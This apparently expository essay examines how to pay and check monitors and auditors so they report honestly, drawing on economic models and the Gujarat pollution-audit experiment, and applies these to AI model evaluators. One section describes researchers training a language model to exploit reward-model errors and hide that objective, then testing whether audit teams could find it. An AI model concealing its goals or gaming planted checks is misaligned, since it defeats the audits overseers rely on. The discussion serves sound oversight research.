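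Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and taking £5 million each. Someone with a number very close to 1 refuses, because revealing the evidence gives them about an even chance of £10.1 million. Someone with a slightly lower number can infer that anybody still willing to deal has a number no better than their own, so they refuse too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, so nobody agrees. A criminal middleman could still broker a deal under these rules, so the full version also makes the winning margin random.

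Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that, if outsiders can pay rewards but not impose losses, any scheme that blocks every bribe for these two people costs at least about half the simple reward. If only one of them has a secret, the minimum is about 63% of the simple reward. Adding potential whistleblowers lowers the cost further.

The scheme is awkward for AI regulation, since it would sometimes pay a company millions because an evaluator had found a flaw in its product. This also reduces the company's reason to prevent flaws, although the regulator can limit the damage by giving the company worse numbers. Stapenhurst and Clausen acknowledge other limitations. Repeated dealings between an auditor and a company can sustain collusion here too, and it is hard to prevent them by assigning auditors at random when there are only a few large firms. The scheme also needs someone incorruptible to run the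 draw, and it assumes that nobody punishes a person for refusing a bribe.

### When the firm threatens instead of paying

A companion paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), studies a firm that threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the outsiders intervene. The firm sees the intervention but not the monitor's message. If outsiders intervene only when the monitor reports a problem, the firm can infer from an intervention that the monitor reported one, so it can retaliate exactly when the monitor has reported.

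Suppose retaliation would lower the monitor's payoff by 60, and an honest report would raise it by 30 through rewards and reputation. If outsiders intervene after every report and never otherwise, reporting brings certain retaliation, so the monitor stays silent. The firm loses nothing by making the threat, because it never has to carry it out. The outsiders see no reports and may conclude that all is well. An earlier version, *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (2013), calls this outcome "silent corruption".

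Suppose the outsiders intervene after 60% of adverse reports and also, at random, in 20% of cases without one. If the firm retaliates after every intervention, reporting raises the monitor's risk of retaliation from 20% to 60%. Since retaliation would cause the monitor a loss of 60, reporting adds an expected loss of 24 (40% of 60). This is less than the 30 that an honest report is worth to the monitor, so it reports. The firm also loses more by carrying out its threat, because it must sometimes punish a monitor that made no adverse report.

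Under this scheme, the outsiders ignore 40% of real warnings, which may be unacceptable if the warning concerns a dangerous AI model. In this example, only the gap between the intervention rates with and without a report affects the monitor, so the outsiders could instead act on every report and intervene in 60% of the other cases. They would then intervene unnecessarily in most cases without a report. A surprise second test might be a small enough burden to use this often, but a ban on release would not be.

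### A small evaluator with public pay

A small nonprofit that tests AI models may depend on access that the company can withdraw. If the nonprofit publishes its fees, outsiders can more easily spot conflicts of interest, but the company also learns what amount a bribe has to exceed. A regulator could publish the rules of a reward scheme and the average reward while keeping each evaluator's reward confidential.

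It could also leave the fee public and hide the level of checking. Suppose the evaluator forfeits a $300,000 fee if a back-check exposes a false report. Its expected loss from lying is $15,000 if the chance of exposure is 5% and $270,000 if the chance is 90%, and the company would not know which applied. But even $270,000 is tiny compared with a $2 billion delay, so the company could offer $1 million to be safe. Secret checking helps only if the evaluator has much more to lose than its fee, or if the company finds large payments hard to hide.

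The company's control over access is the bigger weakness. In the worked example, no secret reward exceeds 50, so the company can silence every evaluator at no cost by threatening to withdraw access worth 60 to each of them. If random interventions reduced the expected loss to 24, as above, about a third of the evaluators would have rewards large enough to make them report.

Random intervention also requires confidential reports. If an evaluator publishes an adverse report under its own name, the company knows who is responsible, whatever the regulator does afterwards. Even with confidential reports, a company that has given only one evaluator access knows whom to suspect. A right of access that the company cannot end after an unwelcome finding would protect such an evaluator better than random intervention or confidential reports, because it removes the company's means of retaliation.

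## Rahman's model: paying a monitor whose report cannot be checked

Tirole's reward works because outsiders can verify the evidence they pay for. Many monitors produce only soft information, and outsiders often cannot even tell whether the monitor looked. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) asks how to pay such a monitor.

In Rahman's example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the money in the till every night and tell her whether it matches the bills. She is too busy to count it herself. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, he can collect it without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count. Earlier economists had recommended something like the flat wage for soft information because they assumed that observing took no effort. Rahman points out that their solution fails if observing takes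 the monitor any effort.

In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

### What a catch has to pay

Suppose Ann takes money from one till in ten, counting costs Bob $5 in effort, and a count always reveals missing money. If Bob skips the count and always reports a match, he loses only the reward for catching Ann's withdrawals. Counting is therefore worthwhile only if

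0.1 × (reward for a catch) ≥ $5,

so a catch must pay at least $50. In general, the reward has to be at least the cost of looking divided by the share of cases that Ann plants.

With that reward alone, Bob could report a mismatch every night without counting. He would collect $50 one night in ten, or $5 a night on average. To prevent this, Ann must make each false alarm cost him at least $5.56, which is $5 divided by 0.9, the share of nights when she leaves the till alone. She can either fine him that amount for a false alarm or pay him that amount for correctly reporting a match.

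| What Bob does | Average gain per night with a fine for false alarms | Average gain per night with pay for correct clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | $0 | $5 |
| Always reports a match | $0 | $5 |
| Always reports a mismatch | $0 | $5 |

These are the smallest payments that work, so Ann would add a little to make counting strictly better than guessing. The version without fines costs her $10 a night for work that costs Bob $5. She may have to accept this if Bob has no money to pay fines. A fine for missing a plant could also replace part of the reward.

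If Ann planted only one till in a hundred, she would have to pay $500 for a catch. Rahman allows payments to grow without limit and treats the result as a benchmark. In practice, payments are usually capped, and the cap determines how rare the plants can be. If Ann can pay no more than $100 for a catch, she has to plant at least one till in twenty.

Ann must also tie each payment to what she did that night. If she only checked that Bob reported mismatches about as often as she took money, he could report a mismatch on a random one in ten nights without ever counting. Rahman (2009), an earlier version of the paper, uses a similar example to explain why the contract has to depend on the secret.

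Several organisations already test monitors this way. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly selected officers. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, employers mix in images whose quality they already know. The tester knows the right answer in advance, unlike someone doing a back-check.

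### Robinson, Friday and the endless chain of monitors

Rahman's formal model has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Friday can work or shirk, and Robinson can monitor or rest. Working and monitoring each take one unit of effort. If Robinson monitors, he learns whether Friday worked. If he rests, he sees only the equivalent of a coin toss.

Friday cannot work all the time in this model. If he did, Robinson would know the right report without looking and would rest, and Friday would then have no reason to work. The owner therefore secretly tells Friday to shirk now and then. Suppose that 90% of the time she tells Friday to work, and 20% of the time she tells Robinson to monitor. When Robinson monitors, he earns about 1.1 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking. Friday earns 5 if the owner told him to work and told Robinson to monitor, and Robinson reports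 that Friday worked. Each gets nothing otherwise.

When Friday shirks, the owner loses whatever he would have produced by working. Rahman suggests the owner could avoid this loss by asking Friday to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be to plant the flaw in a copy of the model that nobody will release.

Rahman proves that this arrangement doesn't require an endless chain of monitors, with someone watching Robinson, someone else watching that person, and so on. Suppose Bob finds that he can weigh the coins instead of counting them. If weighing would lead to the same reports as counting whatever anyone else did, Ann has no reason to object, because Bob would still catch every shortage. If the reports would sometimes differ, Ann can plant a case that reveals the difference and adjust his pay. She can use different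 plants against different shortcuts, so she doesn't need one test that catches them all.

The argument assumes that Ann can plant every relevant kind of discrepancy. An AI evaluator might learn a shortcut that finds the flaws a regulator typically plants but misses flaws that arise by accident. The regulator would reward the evaluator for using the shortcut, even though it made the evaluation worse. To detect the shortcut, the regulator would need to plant flaws that resemble accidental ones, and it may not know what those look like.

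### When Bob finds a real shortage

If someone else takes money from the till on a night when Ann leaves it alone, Bob earns nothing for truthfully reporting a mismatch. Under the contract, Ann pays him on those nights only if he reports no mismatch.

In Rahman's story, Bob infers from a mismatch that Ann took the money, so the story doesn't allow for a thief. The formal model also rules out unplanted violations, but it does so because Friday always works when told to, expecting Robinson to notice if he doesn't. If Robinson reported that Friday had shirked against instructions, neither of them would be paid. This makes sense as a punishment for Friday, but a monitor who found a genuine problem would lose his pay too.

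Occasional theft does little damage as long as Bob can't tell it from a plant. Suppose a waiter steals from 5% of the tills that Ann leaves alone. When Bob finds money missing, there is a 69% chance that Ann took it. Reporting the shortage earns him about $34 on average and hiding it earns less than $2, so he will report it. But counting is slightly less attractive than before, because on a night with a theft he would have done better to report a match without looking. Ann can correct this by raising the reward for a catch to about $53 and the payment for a correct clean report to about $5.85.

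The contract fails if Bob can recognise Ann's withdrawals. Suppose she always takes a $20 bill, and one night $7.35 is missing. Bob knows that Ann didn't take it, so he would earn nothing by reporting the theft and $5.85 by hiding it.

An AI regulator could reduce this danger by paying for planted flaws and any real flaws it can verify, such as one shown by a working attack on a model's safeguards. It could not verify a judgement that the company's safety team is too weak, and that problem would also be difficult to plant convincingly.

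### When the monitored party sells the secret

If Ann takes the money herself, only she knows about the planted shortage. If she instead asks a cashier to leave the till short on certain nights, the cashier can tell Bob which nights, and Bob can give the right answer without counting. This saves him $5 a night, so he would pay up to $5 for the information. Ann can't stop the trade by raising the rewards, because Bob would collect the larger rewards without counting too.

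The cashier may be willing to give Bob the information for free, because once Bob stops counting, the cashier can steal on the nights when Ann expects a full till. If each theft is worth $30, the cashier gains an average of $27 a night and Bob saves $5. To Ann, Bob appears to be doing an excellent job, since he reports every planted shortage and no others.

Rahman acknowledges the "overt failure to be collusion-proof" as a notable weakness of his contracts. He treats collusion as an additional problem and does not try to solve it fully, though he offers some partial defences. Robinson may ignore what Friday tells him, in which case Friday has no reason to tell the truth. The owner can also change Friday's pay so that he earns something when Robinson wrongly reports that he worked. Friday then has no reason to tell Robinson the truth for free, but Rahman concedes that the owner can't stop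 Robinson from paying for it.

A second worker makes a stronger contract possible. In one of Rahman's arrangements, the owner sometimes tells one of two workers to shirk, but never both. If Robinson is wrong about one worker, he pays a penalty to the other. All payments are between Robinson and the workers, so the three cannot take money from the owner by agreeing on a story.

The 2009 version gives a general condition for contracts that resist groups whose members share everything they know. Roughly, every way a group could disobey has to change the pattern of reports. Robinson and Friday fail this condition because the owner learns about Friday's work only through Robinson. If Friday tells Robinson his instructions, both can rest and their reports will still look perfect.

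Like Friday, an AI company usually knows what the evaluator is supposed to find, because the regulator needs help from the company's engineers to insert a flaw into its model. The company could tell the evaluator about the flaw in return for a lenient report on everything else, without paying any money. The regulator could avoid this problem by altering a copy of the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and companies guard those closely.

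### Paying two monitors to agree

Outsiders can do without the secret if they hire a second monitor and pay both for giving the same answer. Computer scientists call this peer prediction, because each monitor's pay depends on how well its report predicts the other's. Azrieli (2021), in *Monitoring experts*, works out the cheapest contract when outsiders cannot make pay depend on the truth, for example because they will learn it only in the distant future. In his model, the question has two possible answers, experts become more accurate as they work harder, and outsiders cannot fine them. The cheapest contract pays the experts only when they all give the same answer.

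Suppose two evaluators test a model's safeguards. As in the earlier example, there is a 20% chance of a serious hole, and careful testing finds a hole 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Testing costs each evaluator $100,000. They must be paid more for agreeing that there is a hole, the rarer answer, because otherwise both would do well by always reporting none. The smallest payments that make honest testing worthwhile are about $820,000 each if both report a hole and $156,000 each if both report none. If they disagree, they get nothing.

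| What both evaluators do | Average gain for each |
|---|---|
| Test and report honestly | $131,000 |
| Report no hole without testing | $156,000 |
| Report a hole without testing | $820,000 |

Neither evaluator wants to depart alone from any of these three patterns, and honest testing pays them the least. The company makes this worse because it prefers a clean report. It would help the evaluators agree on one, and it could add a side payment to make up for the extra money they would earn by agreeing on a false alarm instead.

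Azrieli accepts that experts could coordinate on one answer without collecting any information. He argues that this may be hard if they can't communicate and neither answer is the obvious choice. In that case, looking at the evidence gives them something to coordinate on. This argument seems weak for AI evaluators, because many of them know each other and "no serious problem" is an obvious default when serious problems are rare. False alarms are easier to prevent, because outsiders can require both evaluators to name the same hole. Two evaluators who have neither tested the model nor talked to each other are unlikely to name the same one by chance.

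Azrieli notes that Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) found a way to remove the bad outcomes when workers do several tasks. With several tasks, outsiders can compare how often two evaluators agree about the same model with how often their reports on different models match. If the evaluators call every model safe, the two rates are equal and outsiders can pay them nothing. However, the evaluators could still collude through a slightly more elaborate arrangement, such as calling one company's models safe and another's unsafe.

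Adding evaluators makes coordination harder, but spreading the same total effort across them makes the evidence worse. Azrieli measures effort by how much it raises an expert's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. For a fixed total, two experts who are each right 75% of the time are more useful than three who are each right two thirds of the time. A pair with accuracies of 87.5% and 62.5% is better still, before counting the cost of effort. This favours a few thorough evaluations over many superficial ones.

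A third person can also break up an agreement to lie. In Baliga's *The not-so-secret-agent*, a manager called Andrew can challenge what workers claim about their own ability. A challenged worker pays a fine and must then choose between overtime for $100 and a day off. Able workers prefer the overtime and less able ones prefer the day off, so the choice reveals whether the worker lied. Andrew collects the fine if the worker lied and pays one himself if not. He doesn't need to know anyone's ability, only how the workers usually behave. The only equilibrium outcome is that the workers tell the truth and Andrew doesn't challenge them.

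For AI evaluators, the equivalent might be choosing whether to bet on a retest's result. An evaluator that has tested the safeguards carefully would accept odds that a lazy one should refuse. This again requires someone honest who can run the retest.

### Giving the auditor a stake in the asset

An auditor can also bear the consequences of its own judgement. Iossa and Legros (2004), in *Auditing and Property Rights*, study a company that manages an asset such as a forest or an electricity network. The company's management affects the asset's future value, but outsiders observe neither that value nor the auditor's work. In their solution, the auditor can buy the right to use the asset at a price set in advance. If it does, the company receives a payment.

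Suppose the right to use a forest is worth $100 million if the previous manager looked after it and $40 million if not, with an even chance of each. The auditor can buy it for $70 million. If the auditor buys without investigating, it breaks even on average. If it investigates first, it buys only the healthy forest and gains $30 million half the time, or $15 million on average. It will investigate as long as this costs less than $15 million. Outsiders can also infer from the purchase that the forest is healthy, and the payment gives the manager a reason to keep it that way.

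The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had proposed motivating a monitor by making it the owner of the firm. Rahman objects that an owner who pays workers according to its own reports saves money by reporting that they shirked. Iossa and Legros avoid a similar problem by setting the asset's price in advance, so an auditor that falsely reports a low value misses out on the asset instead of getting it for less.

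Iossa and Legros study auditors who don't look. They distinguish this problem from collusion, the focus of most earlier work on dishonest auditors. Collusion would still limit what outsiders could pay the manager. In the forest example, an auditor that bought a neglected forest would lose $30 million. If the manager's payment were larger than that, the two could arrange the purchase and share the difference.

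Iossa and Legros report that Argentina adopted a similar system for its electricity transmission and distribution networks. A concession lasts 95 years, but firms can bid for a majority stake every ten years. If the existing owner bids the most, it keeps the company; otherwise the winner pays its bid to the existing owner. A firm that has let the network decay can therefore expect a lower price when it leaves. They knew of no other country with such contracts.

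This approach suits AI oversight less well. Iossa and Legros assume that the asset's money value and its public benefits rise together, as they may for a forest. But an AI model with weak safeguards could be more profitable than a safer one if other people bear most of the harm. An auditor with an option on the model would then investigate its profitability and have the same reason as any shareholder to play down its dangers. An auditor with a stake in the losses would have interests closer to those of outsiders. An insurer that had to pay for harm caused by the model would have such a stake, but only in harms that could be traced to the model and that the insurer could afford.

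### Planting a hidden objective in a language model

AI researchers have shown that they can plant a flaw in a model for others to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They taught it which answers reward models score highly, then trained it to give those answers and to conceal that this was its objective. They then asked four teams to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. The teams did not know the objective or how the model had been trained.

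Three teams, all with access to the model's weights and training data, found the hidden objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and examined the model's internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. The exercise tested auditing methods, not pay, so it gives no evidence about how evaluators would respond to a reward for finding a hidden objective. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate how often audits succeed.

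Under Rahman's contract, the reward a regulator must offer would depend heavily on the evaluator's access. If an evaluator sometimes misses a planted flaw, the reward for finding one must be at least the cost of looking divided by the product of two numbers, the share of cases with a planted flaw and the chance of finding it. Suppose thorough testing costs $100,000 more than a superficial test, and the regulator plants a flaw in one evaluation in ten. An evaluator that finds 80% of planted flaws needs a reward of at least $1.25 million for each one it finds. If restricted access lowers its chance to 5%, the reward must be at least $20 million.

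Larger rewards require larger penalties for false alarms. If an evaluator could win the reward simply by reporting that something was wrong, the minimum penalty would rise from about $139,000 to $2.2 million, which a small nonprofit could not pay. Requiring the evaluator to identify the flaw would lower the minimum penalty, since a blind guess would rarely be right, but it would not reduce the $20 million reward. A regulator would probably do better to secure access to the weights and training data before offering to pay for finding flaws.

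## The Gujarat experiment: changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Tirole, Ortner and Chassang, and Rahman use theory to work out how monitors should respond to different kinds of pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested some of the same ideas on working auditors in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change who chose, paid and checked the auditors of 233 industrial plants for two years, and left 240 similar plants under the old rules. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the dirtiest plants polluted less.

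### Plants that bought their own audits

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

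The system had formal safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. Plants had good reason to fear an honest report, since the board had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them in the year before the experiment.

Audit prices suggest that many auditors did little work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants under the old rules paid 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Manufacturers complained in court that this made the audits pointless. The court upheld the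 audits in 2010 and ordered the board to put the data "to meaningful use", according to a Harvard Kennedy School (2016) teaching case.

The readings looked suspicious. For suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old rules put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of that limit and 7% above it. When independent teams measured the same chimneys, they found 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit.

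The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit but the independent readings did not, as they would have if plants had been aiming to pollute exactly as much as the law allowed. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have run their filters harder on those days. That could make an honest reading lower than a surprise one, but it hardly explains why nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in the same narrow band.

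Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. A plant gains nothing from a report that makes it look dirtier than it is, so a bribe can't explain these readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample. The old system seems to have produced both auditors who skipped proper sampling and auditors who hid violations.

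### The reform

The new rules changed four things:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers drew auditors at random |
| Payer and fee | The plant paid a negotiated fee, 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool of money raised for the study paid 45,000 rupees, set in advance |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Back-checks of 20% of readings |
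| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

The researchers set the fee to cover the average cost of a real audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges audited a different class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. Auditors knew that the chance of a back-check was 20% but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

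In the first year, every auditor earned the same amount per audit, regardless of what the back-checks found. In the second year, the researchers scored each auditor by how far its readings differed from the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees because lower pay for the less accurate auditors funded the bonuses for the more accurate ones.

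To compare the two systems, the researchers also needed true readings from plants under the old rules, so late in the second year they sent the same colleges to a sample of these plants. They did not warn the auditors, and they kept the results from the board. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution at 408 plants from both groups, including plants that had filed no audit. These mattered because about 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, despite the legal duty, and the worst polluters had the most reason not to file.

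### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Most of the false reporting disappeared:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| The same, water pollutants only | 27 points | 11 points |
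| The same, air pollutants only | 31 points | −3 points |
| Average gap between audits and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of all readings as within the legal limit, while back-checks showed that 56% were. The difference of 29 percentage points is the rate of false compliance. Under the new rules it fell to about 5 points, and the remaining false compliance was in water pollution readings. Auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit, so the reform did not make every auditor honest.

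The last row shows how far off the readings were in standard deviations, which measure how much readings vary between plants. For one measure of organic pollution in water, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so the old gap of 0.30 is about 61 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit of 30.

The new rules did not work simply by attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself, Duflo and colleagues found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. Comparing these firms' readings with back-checks gives a less precise result in the same direction. The firms evidently reported differently when customers could dismiss them than when someone else had assigned them and might check their work.

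Plants responded by polluting less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, reports a 28% fall on a different measure. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

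The board's penalties explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was more than ten times over. Moderately dirty plants had little to fear from an accurate report and changed little, while the dirtiest plants cleaned up enough to be less conspicuous. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300.

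### Which change did the work

The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so the experiment shows only that they worked as a package. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence about each change.

When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its trend, while reports under the old rules stayed flat. Auditors had been reporting too little pollution, so the higher readings were probably more accurate. But at the start of that year the auditors also received new assignments and saw how their first-year readings compared with the back-checks. Either could have made them more careful without any bonus.

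Back-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. Late in the experiment, auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after the colleges had back-checked one of their plants. The plants still paid these auditors, so the risk of exposure seems to have mattered despite this conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The higher fee probably did little by itself. Auditors under the new rules received about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but taking the samples properly cost them about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them, so honest work didn't earn them a large profit that they would fear losing. Duflo and colleagues expect that without checks on their work, auditors would have kept the higher fee or passed some of it back to the plant. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when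 the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

They also argue that each change needs the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency wins more business, and an occasional back-check may not outweigh that incentive. If a lottery assigns auditors but the fee is too low to pay for sampling, auditors will still make up the readings. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show which changes a regulator should choose if it can afford only two of the four.

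The bonus was also far smaller than Tirole's formula suggests. The most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the least accurate. A plant that feared losing its electricity could surely have paid more than that for a false reading. Perhaps auditors feared losing their certification, or plants hesitated to bribe a stranger who might report them. In Tirole's terms, the bribe was wasteful enough for a small reward to outweigh it. This is encouraging for outsiders with little money, but two years may be too short for plants and auditors to learn to deal with each other under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken over time, for instance if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

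### What the regulator kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. A court had created the audits, so it also had to approve the change, which took until 2015. Plants now pay a fixed price, and software assigns auditors to them at random so that neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence the choice. The board was still assigning auditors by lot for 2020–21, according to *Gazette Notifications* (2020) by Simpliance, a company that tracks Indian regulations.

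The board did not introduce the back-checks. 3ie reports that, as of 2019, officials read through the audit reports instead of sending academics to measure again. None of the officials gave a reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors may explain it. An official can spot a suspicious number in a report but can't verify a plant's emissions without measuring them. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures for how accurate the reports have been since 2015, so their accounts don't show whether a lottery and a fixed fee are enough without back-checks.

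Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the scheme but did not change their rules. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had an established body of outside auditors.

Ten years after Gujarat's reform, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors and bar them from having a financial interest in the company they audit or accepting gifts from it. The rules leave the audit fee to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's tasks, and it is unclear how that fits with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid.

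### Factory auditors who come back

Evidence from another industry supports the idea that the payer matters. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studies auditors who inspect working conditions in factories that supply multinational companies. Such audits can fail badly. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them behind locked emergency exits.

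Short and colleagues analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer of its goods did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues had expected this, because returning auditors tend to look where they looked last time and may have become friendly with the managers. Teams that were less experienced, less trained or all male also reported fewer violations.

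Nobody assigned the payer or the auditor at random in these audits, and nobody went back to check whether the reports were accurate. A buyer may choose to pay for audits of suppliers it already distrusts. A returning auditor may find fewer problems partly because the factory has fixed those from the last visit. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment that who pays the auditor affects how lenient the report is, though it covers far more countries and auditors.

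The finding on repeat visits supports rotating auditors, but false reports were common in Gujarat even though the old rules limited an auditor to three years at the same plant. A plant that has to change auditors can still choose another lenient one.

### Applying the reform to AI evaluators

Gujarat's back-checks worked because there were many measurements and a second team could repeat one in a day. Suppose an auditor visits ten plants three times a year and takes nine readings at each visit, for a total of 270. Back-checking 20% of them would cover 54 readings. If the auditor reported false compliance as often as auditors did under the old rules, the back-checks would expose about 16 false readings a year, easily enough to distinguish it from an honest auditor.

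An AI evaluator produces far fewer reports. Suppose it completes three evaluations a year and, as in the earlier example, 20% of models have a serious hole in their safeguards and a careful team finds a hole 80% of the time. If an idle evaluator always wrote a clean report, a second team would contradict it in only 16% of cases. With back-checks of 20% of evaluations, the regulator would catch it about once in ten years. Even if a second team repeated every evaluation, it would contradict the idle evaluator only about once every two years. It would also contradict an honest evaluator about once in ten years, because careful teams sometimes miss things, so a regulator that punished the first contradiction would punish some honest evaluators.

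Back-checks would work much better on evidence that an evaluator has recorded. A second team can rerun a list of prompts within hours, and a stored copy of the model does not change between visits as a factory's emissions do. The team could find out whether a reported attack works, or whether the evaluator ran the tests listed in its report. The company would have to keep that copy available and give the second team the same access as the first. Planted flaws, as in Rahman's model, could reveal idle evaluators sooner.

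Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 audit firms took part each year, and more firms wanted the work than the researchers could use. Few organisations can test an advanced AI model, and some of those cover only one kind of risk. A lottery among just four evaluators would still be useful. If one of them is lenient, a company that chooses its own evaluator can hire that one every time, but a lottery would assign it only a quarter of the time. However, each evaluator would be assigned to the same company about once every four releases, so it could still hope for later jobs or consulting work.

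A new evaluator also has to learn how a company's systems work before it can test them well. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors might stay for more than a year at a time where starting with a new client is costly. But in the factory audits, reports seemed to become more lenient when the same people returned. One compromise, which nobody has tested, is to keep an evaluator for a few releases and back-check it more often towards the end. Gujarat's plants were also legally required to submit an audit, whereas an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can refuse the one the lottery picks.

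The bonus for accuracy is the hardest part to transfer. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures, and the law set the limits. Some AI results are similar, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses in a fixed test. But outsiders mostly want to know whether the safeguards are good enough for release, and two careful teams can disagree about that even with identical results. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team would invite the same coordination that weakens Azrieli's contract. Paying only for repeatable results would avoid this but encourage evaluators to neglect everything else. The Gujarat bonus had the same limitation, since it covered the pollution readings but not the auditors' advice on how to reduce pollution.

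Fixed fees from a pool transfer more easily because they don't require anyone to know the true answer. The fee has to cover real testing, or evaluators will skimp on it, as Gujarat's auditors did at 24,000 rupees. But much more money is at stake in AI. The Gujarat plants were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million invested in each. A bonus of $350 may have been enough to discourage bribes there, but an AI company facing a $2 billion delay could offer far more.

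Accurate reports would also have to lead to consequences. In Gujarat, the plants that changed their behaviour were those the board was likely to shut down. If no authority can delay a release or fine the company after an adverse report, an AI company would be like the plants slightly over the limit, which went on polluting even though their audits were more accurate.

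## Financial auditors and rating agencies: liability, inspection and rewards for insiders

Listed companies pay their own auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did before the reform, but an auditor that approves false accounts can face a ruinous lawsuit. Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, points out that standard theory does not explain this arrangement. Under that theory, auditors should earn more for an adverse report, which he calls a "carrot", but real auditors usually get a flat fee and face the threat of a lawsuit, the "stick".

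He first works through a model in which the manager and the auditor can make an enforceable bribe, as in Tirole's model. The manager wants to continue every project, while shareholders would rather close a bad one. The cheapest contract pays the auditor a bonus for reporting that the project is bad. Lawsuits are a poor substitute because a court may also punish an honest auditor that missed the problem, and an auditor that dislikes risk wants a higher fee to accept that possibility. The threat of a lawsuit always makes shareholders worse off if the auditor can invent bad news as well as hide it, but a moderate fine helps if the auditor can only hide bad news.

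### Collusion without a bribe

Acemoglu answers the puzzle with a second model, in which the manager cannot pay bribes. The auditor makes a profit on the client each year, and the manager can dismiss the auditor. If the manager dismisses any auditor that reports bad news, the auditor may stay silent to keep the client.

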